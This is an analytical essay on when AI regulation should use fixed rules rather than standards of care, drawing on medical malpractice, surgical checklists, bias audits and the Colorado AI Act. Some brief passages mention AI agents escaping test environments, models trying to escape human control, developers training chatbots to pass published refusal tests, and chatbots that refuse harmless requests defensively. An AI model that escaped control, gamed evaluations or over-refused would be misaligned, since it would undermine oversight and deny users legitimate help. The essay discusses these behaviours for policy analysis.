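### Does more liability make care safer?

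Most other research has looked at the amount of liability instead of the standard of care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether patients do better where doctors face a greater risk of being sued. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link and five found limited evidence of one. In obstetrics, nine studies found no significant link and seven found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link.

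In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published with the review, Sage and Underhill (2020) accept the overall answer but point out a weakness in the research behind it. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of liability included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance, all of which can rise because care is bad. If doctors in one county are careless and patients often sue them, a researcher will see a lot of liability alongside a lot of injuries, even if the lawsuits are making the doctors more careful than they would otherwise be.

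A study of the US military avoids this problem because the law determined who could sue. Active-duty patients treated on base by military doctors could not sue for malpractice, while their families, and anyone treated at a civilian hospital, could. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared these groups, and also used the closure of base hospitals, which moved many soldiers into care where they could sue. In data covering nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, hospital spending was about 5% lower for patients who could not sue. NBER's summary of the research, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), reports that these patients also had 22% less diagnostic testing, with no evidence of worse outcomes.

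The extra tests look like defensive medicine, care that doctors give mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But soldiers are younger and healthier than most patients, so a missed test may harm them less. Military doctors are also more likely to be on a salary, and doctors paid for each test might respond to lawsuits differently.

The best evidence that liability deters carelessness comes from Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found more preventable injuries in hospitals after states adopted caps. Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, reports that Zabinski and Black compared these five states with 26 others, using hospital discharge records and 22 measures of patient safety. They estimated that the injuries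 covered by those measures rose by 16%, while malpractice payments per doctor fell by 31%.

Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an earlier draft for Jotwell, was surprised that lawsuits would have so much effect. Few injured patients sue, nearly all doctors have insurance, and a doctor's premium usually doesn't depend on her own record. Five states is a small number, and something else may have changed in them at the same time, as the researchers concede. They also relied on billing records, which miss many injuries.

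These results are hard to reconcile with Frakes and Jena's, which rule out an effect as large as 16% on the problems they measured. The two teams counted different things, which may explain the conflict. Zabinski and Black found that mistakes increased gradually over several years, with no noticeable rise in deaths. Studies that counted deaths soon after a reform would have missed the increase in mistakes.

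Recent reviewers still disagree. Needleman argues that Mello's team put too much weight on statistical significance, and says the estimates in all but one of the studies of legal reforms were consistent with worse care after liability fell. That reading is generous, because some of Frakes and Jena's estimates for caps suggest worse care and others suggest better care. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) examined more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps generally reduce spending without making patients worse off. A hospital association funded their review, and they acknowledge that a study may find no effect because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one.

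Sage and Underhill add that lawsuits can do good by uncovering why somebody got hurt. Anaesthesia is probably the best example. In the mid-1980s, the insurer of Harvard's teaching hospitals was paying out far more over anaesthesia accidents than the number of anaesthetists would suggest. A committee studied the accidents and concluded that closer monitoring could have prevented most of them. In 1986 the hospitals published minimum standards, which among other things required an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout and to check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards within months. Anaesthesia became much safer in those years, but better equipment was arriving too, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the standards. In this case negligence claims produced a sensible list of fixed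 requirements.

### Nineteen items, read aloud

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is the best-known success among medical checklists. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud, some before the anaesthetic, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms the patient's identity and operation, checks for allergies, makes sure that any antibiotics she needs were given within the past hour, and counts the sponges. Everyone in the room also introduces themselves.

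Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in rural Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11% to 7%. If the checklist caused both declines in full, it prevented about one death per 140 operations and major complications in one patient in 25.

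The checklist study was not randomised, although people often call it a trial. It compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, so any other improvement in between would look like an effect of the checklist. The fall in deaths was clear only in the four poorer hospitals. In the richer ones, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Complications fell clearly in both groups.

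It is also not obvious how a checklist could cut deaths nearly in half. The researchers tracked six basic safety measures, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. That is a real gain, but it seems small next to the drop in deaths. Perhaps the introductions and briefings made nurses more willing to speak up. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew somebody was collecting data, though the results held whether or not an observer was in the room.

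Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local leader and the support of its management, and the researchers told each team where its existing practice was weak. Staff attended lectures or received direct guidance, and they adapted the checklist to the way they worked. The study is therefore evidence for the whole programme, and a government that copies only the checklist may not get the same result.

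### The same list in Ontario

In July 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each adopted a checklist and in three months afterwards. Their data covered more than 215,000 operations, about 28 times as many as Haynes and colleagues had.

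Deaths within 30 days or before leaving hospital fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths includes a fall of about a fifth but nothing close to a half. Requiring hospitals to adopt and report a checklist therefore did not reproduce the 2009 results. The checklist may still have helped, since a fall of 0.06 percentage points, if real, would have meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

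Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations. In an editorial published with the study, the surgeon and safety researcher Lucian Leape wrote that the most likely explanation was that many hospitals weren't really using it. He pointed out that changing how a surgical team works takes much longer than three months, while ticking boxes on a form is easy. Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain because they were already doing most of what was on the list.

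Sharon Pickering and colleagues (2013) saw what Leape described when they observed 294 operations in five British hospital trusts. Teams attempted the check before the first cut in 87% of operations, but covered all the information in only 55% of those checks. They attempted the final check, which includes the sponge count, in 9% of operations.

Patients did better where hospitals put more effort into introducing the surgical checklist. Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical departments started using the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this change was not statistically significant. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme of training and support. Their deaths after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years, while deaths in the state's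 other hospitals rose from 3.50% to 3.71% (Haynes and colleagues, 2017). Hospitals that volunteer for a programme and finish it may be better managed in other ways, so the Norwegian trial is stronger evidence.

A fixed list can therefore save lives, and it has better experimental support than anything in malpractice law. But an auditor checking Ontario's reports would have found near-perfect compliance even though there was almost no measurable benefit.

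### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is one of the first laws to require an audit of AI systems. An employer that uses software to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before it is used, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days in advance.

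The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the software recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. Federal guidance has long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes 0.7 has complied with the local law and can keep using the software, although the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination. Publishing the ratio also gives rejected women useful evidence for a lawsuit, so a cautious employer has good reason not to publish anything.

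In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, which covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city defined this narrowly, so an employer can decide that its software is exempt because a recruiter considers the score alongside other things, and it doesn't have to tell anyone about that decision. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

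The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Staff at the city's helpline failed to route 75% of the auditors' test calls to the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

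At that point the law was still in force, and the department had agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Better enforcement would probably lead more employers to publish audits. Neither the students nor the comptroller tried to find out whether women or minority applicants would then get more jobs.

The main advantage of a rule is that anyone can check whether a firm has followed it. Local Law 144 lost much of that advantage because each employer decided in private, using a vague standard, whether the law applied to it.

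### How a vague law turns into a checklist

*Working Law* (2016), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, gives a reason to doubt that lawmakers should use standards instead. Edelman studied what American employers did after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it precisely. To show that they were complying, employers wrote policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to one another, and in time respectable employers were expected to have them. Edelman calls them symbolic structures. They all looked like compliance, but some reduced discrimination and others did very little.

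In two 1998 cases, Faragher v. City of Boca Raton and Burlington Industries v. Ellerth, the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence to some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures. Courts should examine whether those procedures work, but checking only that they exist is quicker. Edelman and colleagues read 1,024 federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' compliance structures, often without examining whether they were any good. Through this deference, employers in effect helped to set the legal standard for their own conduct.

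If auditors treat an ethics board, a red team and a published safety policy as evidence of care because careful developers have them, a developer can get all three and change nothing else. This is the main danger for a care audit of AI, and a standard based on customary practice would be especially vulnerable to it.

Some structures do work. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) studied 708 American workplaces over three decades to see how the share of women and black people in management changed after employers introduced different programmes. Diversity training and evaluating managers on diversity did little. Making particular people responsible for results, through a task force or a full-time member of staff, did more. The employers chose their own programmes, so other differences between them may explain some of the results. Still, the finding fits the sepsis hospital fairly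 well, because the hospital had named a responsible manager on a form but had given nobody the job of reading the log.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman extended Edelman's account to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He interviewed people who work on privacy at technology companies and found that these companies' privacy officers, impact assessments, training sessions and audits often had little influence on what engineers built. Companies also bought compliance software from vendors, whose engineers had their own narrow idea of what the law required.

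A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to have an outside assessor examine its privacy programme every two years. PwC covered the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough, even though Facebook had learned during that period that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about millions of its users through a third-party app.

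Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan are more hopeful in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed leading privacy officers in five countries and found that vague duties could make companies take privacy more seriously. In the United States and Germany, where privacy officers had to work out what the law and the public would accept, they had more influence over business decisions than in countries where they mainly filled in forms for a regulator. Senior privacy officers may overestimate their own influence, which would explain part of the disagreement with Waldman, who also interviewed engineers. Because both studies relied on interviews, neither could measure how much harm the companies prevented.

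### A safety case that missed the fire

Engineers have an alternative to checklists called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Like a care audit, it requires its author to think about what could go wrong with that system in those conditions, but it can fail in the same way as a checklist.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan a few minutes after refuelling in the air, killing all fourteen people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

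The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod less than two years before the crash. It was supposed to identify every serious hazard and show how the operators were controlling it. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and had not made this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The case wrongly treated a fire of this kind as improbable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading the reports, and the ministry's team didn't examine them properly.

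Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than thirty years. Writing the safety case therefore became a tick-box exercise. He concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and saved the aircraft.

One disaster can't show how often safety cases fail, because there are no similar inquiries into aircraft that didn't catch fire. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and to have them written by the people who operate the equipment instead of outside consultants. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe.

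The Nimrod's managers concluded that the aircraft was safe because it had gone a long time without a fire. AI developers can make the same mistake when a model has been in use for months without a serious incident.

### What carries over to AI

The surgical checklist is a good model for AI hazards that people already understand, such as the open internet connection behind the incidents that Anthropic disclosed. Checking for a connection is an obvious precaution that is the same every time and takes one person a minute. A checklist would work best if it required the engineer to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. In the disclosed incidents, an engineer who only had to sign a statement that there was no connection would probably have signed it in good faith.

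A checklist works less well when nobody has thought of the danger. Northgate's managers could have had a rule to retest the alert system after a software update and still not have retested it when the cancer centre moved in. A broader rule, such as retesting after any big change in the mix of patients, would have covered the move, but somebody would have had to decide what counted as big.

The change to national medical standards gives some reason to think that clearer expectations would help AI operators. However, there are thousands of hospitals, and the careless ones could learn from the careful ones. The few companies that build the largest models could learn much less from each other, since they may all share the same weakness.

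The weak results on liability may not apply to AI companies. Insurance shields a doctor from most of the cost of a lawsuit, and her mistakes usually hurt one patient at a time. A large developer can face dozens of suits over the same product, as OpenAI does in San Francisco, and it can fix a fault for all its users at once. Mello and colleagues, like Sage and Underhill, favour shifting responsibility from individual doctors to hospitals, partly because organisations can change the conditions in which people make mistakes. That argument is at least as strong for AI, but nobody has tested it there.

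Developers can also practise something like defensive medicine. A chatbot that tells everyone who asks about a headache to see a doctor protects its developer at little cost, while users pay for the unnecessary appointments. The military study suggests that such waste can be considerable and may bring people no benefit. Auditors should therefore count the harmless requests a system refuses as well as the harmful ones it answers.

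Researchers could compare the two approaches directly for a system like Northgate's. They could randomly assign some hospitals to a fixed retesting schedule and others to regular reviews by outside experts, then count the sepsis cases that the alerts missed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% missed to 25%, they would need about 1,250 cases in each group if hospitals were all alike. Northgate alone treats 2,000 a year. Because hospitals differ, the trial would need many of them, but it would be no harder to run than the Norwegian trial. This method would not work for a model that might cause one catastrophe in twenty years, because researchers would have no cases to count until the catastrophe had happened.

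## When is a fixed rule better than a standard of care?

Nobody has yet run such a trial, so choosing between the two approaches depends partly on theory. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats the choice as a question of when to pay for working out what the law requires. A rule costs more to write, and a standard costs more each time somebody applies it.

### How many cases does a rule need?

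Suppose a regulator wants hospitals to retest their alert systems properly. Writing a detailed rule would cost $5 million more than telling hospitals to take reasonable care, because the regulator would have to pay for studies and consult the industry. But the rule would save $50,000 in every later dispute, since nobody would need experts to explain what a careful hospital does. It would pay for itself after

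$5,000,000 / $50,000 = 100 cases

At 40 cases a year, that takes two and a half years. If a new kind of model makes the rule obsolete after eighteen months, the rule will have saved $3 million over 60 cases, $2 million less than it cost. A rewrite might cost less than the original, say $2 million. If the regulator rewrites the rule every eighteen months at that price, each new version gains $1 million, and the whole effort breaks even after four and a half years. If each rewrite costs the full $5 million, every version loses $2 million.

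Fixed rules can also save firms money before any dispute, because firms need less advice to work out what the law requires. If 3,000 hospitals each spend $5,000 less on legal and technical advice, they save $15 million. Rules are therefore worth the expense when many people do much the same thing repeatedly. Hospitals and employers that buy similar software fit this description fairly well. The few companies that build the largest models make rarer and more varied decisions, so a regulator could spend millions on a rule that applies to five firms once.

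These sums assume that the rule and the standard lead to equally good care. An outdated rule can also do harm, for instance if hospitals spend time testing for a fault that newer models don't have.

A rule can be complex. Kaplow separates the question of when the law gets its content from how detailed it is. A tax code can contain thousands of pages of rules, and a judge can apply "reasonable care" by looking at only one or two facts. Standards also become more like rules as courts decide cases. Once an appeal court has held that a hospital must retest its system after its patient population changes, the next hospital's lawyer can look up the decision.

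### Too careful or too careless

Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* that firms may become either more careful or less careful when they can't predict what a court will require, even if courts are right on average.

Suppose a developer can spend $1 million, $2 million or $3 million on safety. Spending $2 million is best for society because it minimises the total of safety costs and expected harm. If the law clearly required $2 million, the developer would spend exactly that and owe nothing. The table shows the developer's expected costs in two situations where the law is unclear. In the first, courts usually recognise very careless or very careful conduct but are unpredictable in between. In the second, few victims sue, and the result depends mostly on luck.

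| Safety spending | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Chance of liability, unclear standard | Developer's cost | Chance of liability, few lawsuits | Developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | $6m | $7m | 90% | $6.4m | 30% | **$2.8m** |
| $2m | $4m | **$6m** | 50% | $4m | 25% | $3m |
| $3m | $3.5m | $6.5m | 10% | **$3.35m** | 20% | $3.7m |

In the first situation the developer spends $3 million, because the extra million greatly reduces its chance of having to pay for all the harm. In the second it spends only $1 million, because spending more on care would hardly change that chance.

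Calfee and Craswell express this as a comparison between two quantities, measured at the level of risk that is best for society:

(1 − F) × L′ and F′ × L

F is a firm's chance of being held liable, L is the expected harm, and F′ and L′ are the rates at which these increase as the firm takes more risk. Firms take too little care if (1 − F)L′, the part of any additional harm that they expect to escape paying for, is larger than F′L, the increase in their chance of paying multiplied by the whole harm. They take too much care if F′L is larger. If courts charge a careless firm only for the harm that better care would have prevented, the F′L term disappears, and uncertainty can only make firms less careful.

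In one of their examples, firms are most likely to do too little when proper care would remove almost all of the risk. The expected harm L is then small, so firms have little fear of having to pay for it. This is a problem for the worst AI hazards, such as a model that helps somebody make a weapon, because a careful developer would want to bring those risks close to zero.

Raising damages can help, but the multiplier usually recommended, one divided by the chance of liability, can be too high. In the second situation, a developer that spends $2 million has a 25% chance of liability, which suggests multiplying damages by four. The developer would then spend $3 million, while tripling damages would lead it to spend $2 million. A court is unlikely to know the figures well enough to pick the right multiplier.

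An auditor or regulator can reduce the uncertainty by publishing findings with reasons, so that firms can see what careful conduct looks like. Firms may welcome this because, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), greater uncertainty hurts them when the authorities are more likely to pursue firms that depart further from what the law requires.

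### Judging a bridge after the flood

Another advantage of rules is that the people who write them don't know how a particular case will turn out. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much knowing the outcome matters. They asked 76 Stanford students about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice and debris could get stuck under the bridge and make the river flood. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1 million of damage. Under the Hand formula, the city should hire the operator only if the chance of a preventable flood was more than 10% a year.

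The evidence left room for disagreement. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past sixty years. One dock inspector had never seen a boat break loose in winter, while a retired inspector remembered four or five cases but no details.

The first group of students acted as members of a planning committee before any flood, and 24% of them (6 of 25) chose to hire an operator. The second group acted as jurors after a barge had jammed under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. They heard nearly the same evidence and had to judge the risk using only what the city could have known. Even so, 57.7% (15 of 26) held the city liable. The judge warned a third group about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently, but 56% (14 of 25) still held the city liable.

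Most of the student jurors condemned a decision that three quarters of the planners had made. The experiment was small, however, and the students decided alone instead of deliberating as a jury would. Kamin and Rachlinski also did not tell them that the bakery had the burden of proof, an instruction that might have helped the city.

In *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, Peters (1999) warns against changing the law because of experiments on hindsight bias. Jurors in real trials face higher stakes and hear from defence lawyers who can try to counter the bias. Jurors may also distrust people who sue, and many victims never reach court, so a reform that removed only the bias against defendants could make the system less fair overall. Peters adds that people who estimate the probability of harm in advance may be the ones who get it wrong.

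Professional training doesn't seem to remove hindsight bias. In an experiment with 84 German judges, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, those who knew about the harm thought it more foreseeable and found negligence more often. Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, found a similar effect in two studies of company bankruptcy with 1,729 participants in total. Attempts to replicate Baruch Fischhoff's original 1975 experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a success with 890 people in 2021 and failures in 2024 and 2025. The studies of judges and lawyers are better evidence for audits because they concern the kind of judgement an auditor makes.

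An accident can also be real evidence about the risk, and courts have handled this possibility inconsistently, according to *Hindsight Evidence*. Suppose the planners in Duluth thought the yearly chance of a flood was equally likely to be 2% or 14%. The average is 8%, too low to justify an operator. After a flood in the first winter, the higher figure is seven times as likely as the lower one, and the average rises to 12.5%. A juror would then be right to think the bridge is dangerous, but wrong to expect the city to have known it beforehand.

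If a rule had required an operator whenever the river rose above a certain level, jurors judging a flood case would only have had to decide whether an operator was there. An auditor who applies a standard of care before any flood also avoids hindsight bias. But she may make the opposite mistake, which Kamin and Rachlinski describe as assuming that what has not happened will not happen.

For audits after an accident, the German researchers suggest giving expert witnesses only the information the defendant had, much like the blind review of Northgate's file. Better instructions might also help. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reports promising results from an instruction against hindsight bias, although the warning in the Duluth experiment failed.

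### Small firms, equal treatment and speed

Small firms often ask for rules because they can't afford a lawyer and an engineer to tell them what "reasonable" means. But a fixed requirement can cost them the most relative to their income. A compulsory $50,000 audit would take 5% of the income of a clinic that earns $1 million a year, and 0.005% of the income of a company that earns $1 billion. Under a standard of care, a clinic that uses AI only to schedule appointments might have to do very little, because a small risk justifies only a small burden. The argument that rules provide certainty is strongest for operators that use common products in ordinary ways. A regulator could give them a short list of steps that normally count as enough care, and leave unusual uses to judgement.

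Rules also make it easier to treat firms equally, since reviewers who judge care often disagree. The EU's AI Act, as Kierans and colleagues describe it, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Two auditors with the same records should get the same answer. But the presumption doesn't cover a model trained with slightly fewer calculations, even if it is more dangerous than one just over the threshold. The Act deals with this by letting the European Commission designate other equally capable models, which requires judgement.

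When technology changes, a standard of care can rise without new legislation, as it did for the tug owners, but a court may take years to confirm what the higher standard requires. The jury's verdict on the Autopilot crash in Key Largo came more than six years after the crash. A regulator with the power to amend technical rules could act within months. Standards adapt faster than statutes, but not necessarily faster than a well-staffed agency. Firms learn what a standard requires more quickly if auditors apply it every year.

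### Passing the test without reducing the risk

A firm that knows how a regulator will measure it can raise its score without improving anything else. Suppose a rule requires chatbots to refuse at least 95% of a published list of 1,000 dangerous requests. A developer could train its chatbot on the list until it refused 99% of them, while the chatbot still answered 30% of similar requests that weren't on the list. An auditor applying a standard of care would test the chatbot with some requests of her own.

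Firms can game standards too. The legal scholar Krawiec argues that there is little evidence that internal compliance systems prevent misconduct, and that many may exist for show and mainly reduce a firm's liability. This fits Edelman's account of employers that set up equal opportunity offices and changed little else. A rule can sometimes be harder to game than a standard. If outside testers wrote 1,000 new requests every year and kept them secret until the test, the developer would have to make the chatbot refuse dangerous requests in general to meet the same 95% threshold.

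### Firms that would rather not know

A negligence lawsuit often depends on what a firm knew, so a firm may decide not to find out. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous fault, which a $100,000 test would detect and a $2 million repair would fix. If unrepaired, the fault has a 25% chance of causing $20 million of harm. Testing the model, and repairing it if necessary, costs an average of $500,000 and prevents an expected $1 million of harm, so a careful developer would run the test.

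If the developer doesn't test, a court could still hold it liable, much like the owner of the tugs without working radios. But the injured person would have to prove that a careful developer would have run this particular test. If that proof succeeds 40% of the time, the developer expects to pay $400,000, which is less than the cost of testing and repairing, so it saves money by not testing.

Some outside pressure works against this. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear security research, based partly on interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of risk management can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. These rewards help only if insurers and courts can tell serious testing from paperwork.

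A rule that required the developer to run the test and send the results to a regulator would solve more of the problem. Anyone could check whether the developer had run the test, and the developer could no longer claim not to know the results. The regulator could then use a standard of care to judge whether the developer had responded well enough to any fault the test found, since the best response would depend on the fault.

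### Harm that negligence law doesn't reach

Rules and standards of care both require a benchmark for a firm's conduct, but lawsuits also require an injured person who can identify the firm responsible. Suppose a new model makes online fraud easier, and the number of victims in a city rises from 100 a year to 150. The model caused a third of the fraud, but no victim can show that it more likely than not caused her loss, so its developer may pay nothing for the 50 additional frauds. If five developers had released similar models, victims would also struggle to prove which one the criminals used.

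Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement to prove which company caused a harm. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), California's supreme court let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, although she couldn't identify the one that made the pills. Each company's damages depended on its market share, which was a meaningful measure because many drug makers had sold the same product. AI models differ in how easily criminals can misuse them, so market share would be a rougher guide to responsibility. A regulator that can inspect safeguards before anyone commits fraud doesn't have to trace individual losses.

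Negligence law also works badly when the possible loss is larger than the firm can pay. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm, and a safeguard that costs $500 million would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected liability without the safeguard is only $100 million. It would therefore rather skip the safeguard, even if it were sure that a court would find it negligent.

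The American nuclear industry has the same problem. Kierans and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap makes quick compensation more likely, but it does not limit the damage an accident can do.

When nobody knows a precaution that would work, the victims of a careful developer bear the loss, as in the earlier example of agents that escape from a test. They may also bear it when the harm comes from too much of a risky activity. Calfee and Craswell mention a railway whose sparks set fire to farmers' fields. A court may require the railway to fit spark arresters but not limit how many trains it runs. Similarly, a court might require tests for each new model without considering whether the developer releases models too often.

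### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks developers of the most advanced AI should be strictly liable. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares them to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger, who have to pay for injuries however careful they were. The law treats an activity this way if it is uncommon and can put others at great risk even when people do it carefully. Using AI is now common, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so the comparison fits building them better than using them.

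Strict liability alone can't make a company pay for a disaster that bankrupts it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate, and therefore wants courts to add punitive damages after smaller accidents so that companies pay for the larger risk in advance. In Harvard Law School's notice for a talk by Weil, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the proposal also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

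Suppose releasing a model carries a 10% chance of a $20 million accident and a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million. Because the smaller accident follows only one such release in ten, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages when it happens for the developer to expect, before release, to pay the full $100 million. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 100,000, the right punitive award would be $100 million, and a court would find it very hard to tell which estimate was correct. Punitive damages also fail if the catastrophe happens before the smaller accident.

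Weil accepts that companies might prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much about catastrophes. The proposal would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to reduce ordinary harm would also tend to reduce the catastrophic risk. Courts would also need expert evidence on how far this is true.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators can act. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability addresses the main problem directly. Choi, who also favours strict liability for now, points out that it encourages developers to use what they know about preventing harm. If they know no affordable way to prevent it, liability only penalises them, though a large enough penalty might persuade them to delay a release.

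### From principles to rules

Regulators can also move from broad principles to detailed rules as they learn and practice matures. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) considers how specific a requirement should be and who should specify it, and applies these questions to nine safety practices, including red-teaming and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Some practices have matured more than others since 2024. After the incidents of 2026, a regulator could easily write a rule requiring developers to check whether a test environment is connected to the internet. But evaluators still have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so a detailed rule on that would be premature. The table applies the same reasoning to other kinds of risk.

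| Kind of risk | Example | Better-suited approach |
|---|---|---|
| Known danger with a cheap, repeatable precaution | Internet connection in a test environment | Fixed rule |
| Ordinary use of a common product | Hospital alert system | Short list of steps, with a standard of care for unusual uses |
| Danger a firm may prefer not to find | Hidden fault in a model | Rule requiring the test, standard of care for the response |
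| New or fast-changing danger | Unfamiliar use of a new model | Standard of care, with published findings |
| Harm that victims can't trace | Fraud using AI | Inspection of safeguards before harm |
| Loss larger than the firm can pay | Help with making a weapon | Checks before release, with compulsory insurance |
| Danger with no known precaution | Agents that escape despite every safeguard | Strict liability, or a ban if the possible loss is too large |

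## What happened when legislatures wrote a duty of care into AI law?

A legislature can combine a standard with rules by requiring reasonable care and then listing steps that count towards it. Colorado did this in May 2024, in the first broad American law on the use of AI in important decisions. The law applied to "high-risk" systems, which make or heavily influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. Developers and operators each had to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination" (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), which meant a system unlawfully putting people at a disadvantage because of their race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic.

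According to HR Dive, operators had to set up a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year and within 90 days of any modification. They also had 90 days to tell Colorado's attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, about any discrimination they discovered, according to a summary from the New Mexico Legislature.

A firm that followed every step gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and he could overcome the presumption with evidence of carelessness, such as emails showing that an operator's assessment had found a problem that nobody dealt with.

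This presumption probably protected firms less than it seems. Whoever sues for carelessness normally has to prove it, so the attorney general would have needed such emails anyway. In many American courts, a presumption also stops applying once the other side offers real evidence against it. Firms could use it mainly to learn what the state expected of them.

### Repealed before it took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act reluctantly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that he objected to its "complex compliance regime" and set up a working group to revise the act. In 2025 legislators could not agree on a revision, so they postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

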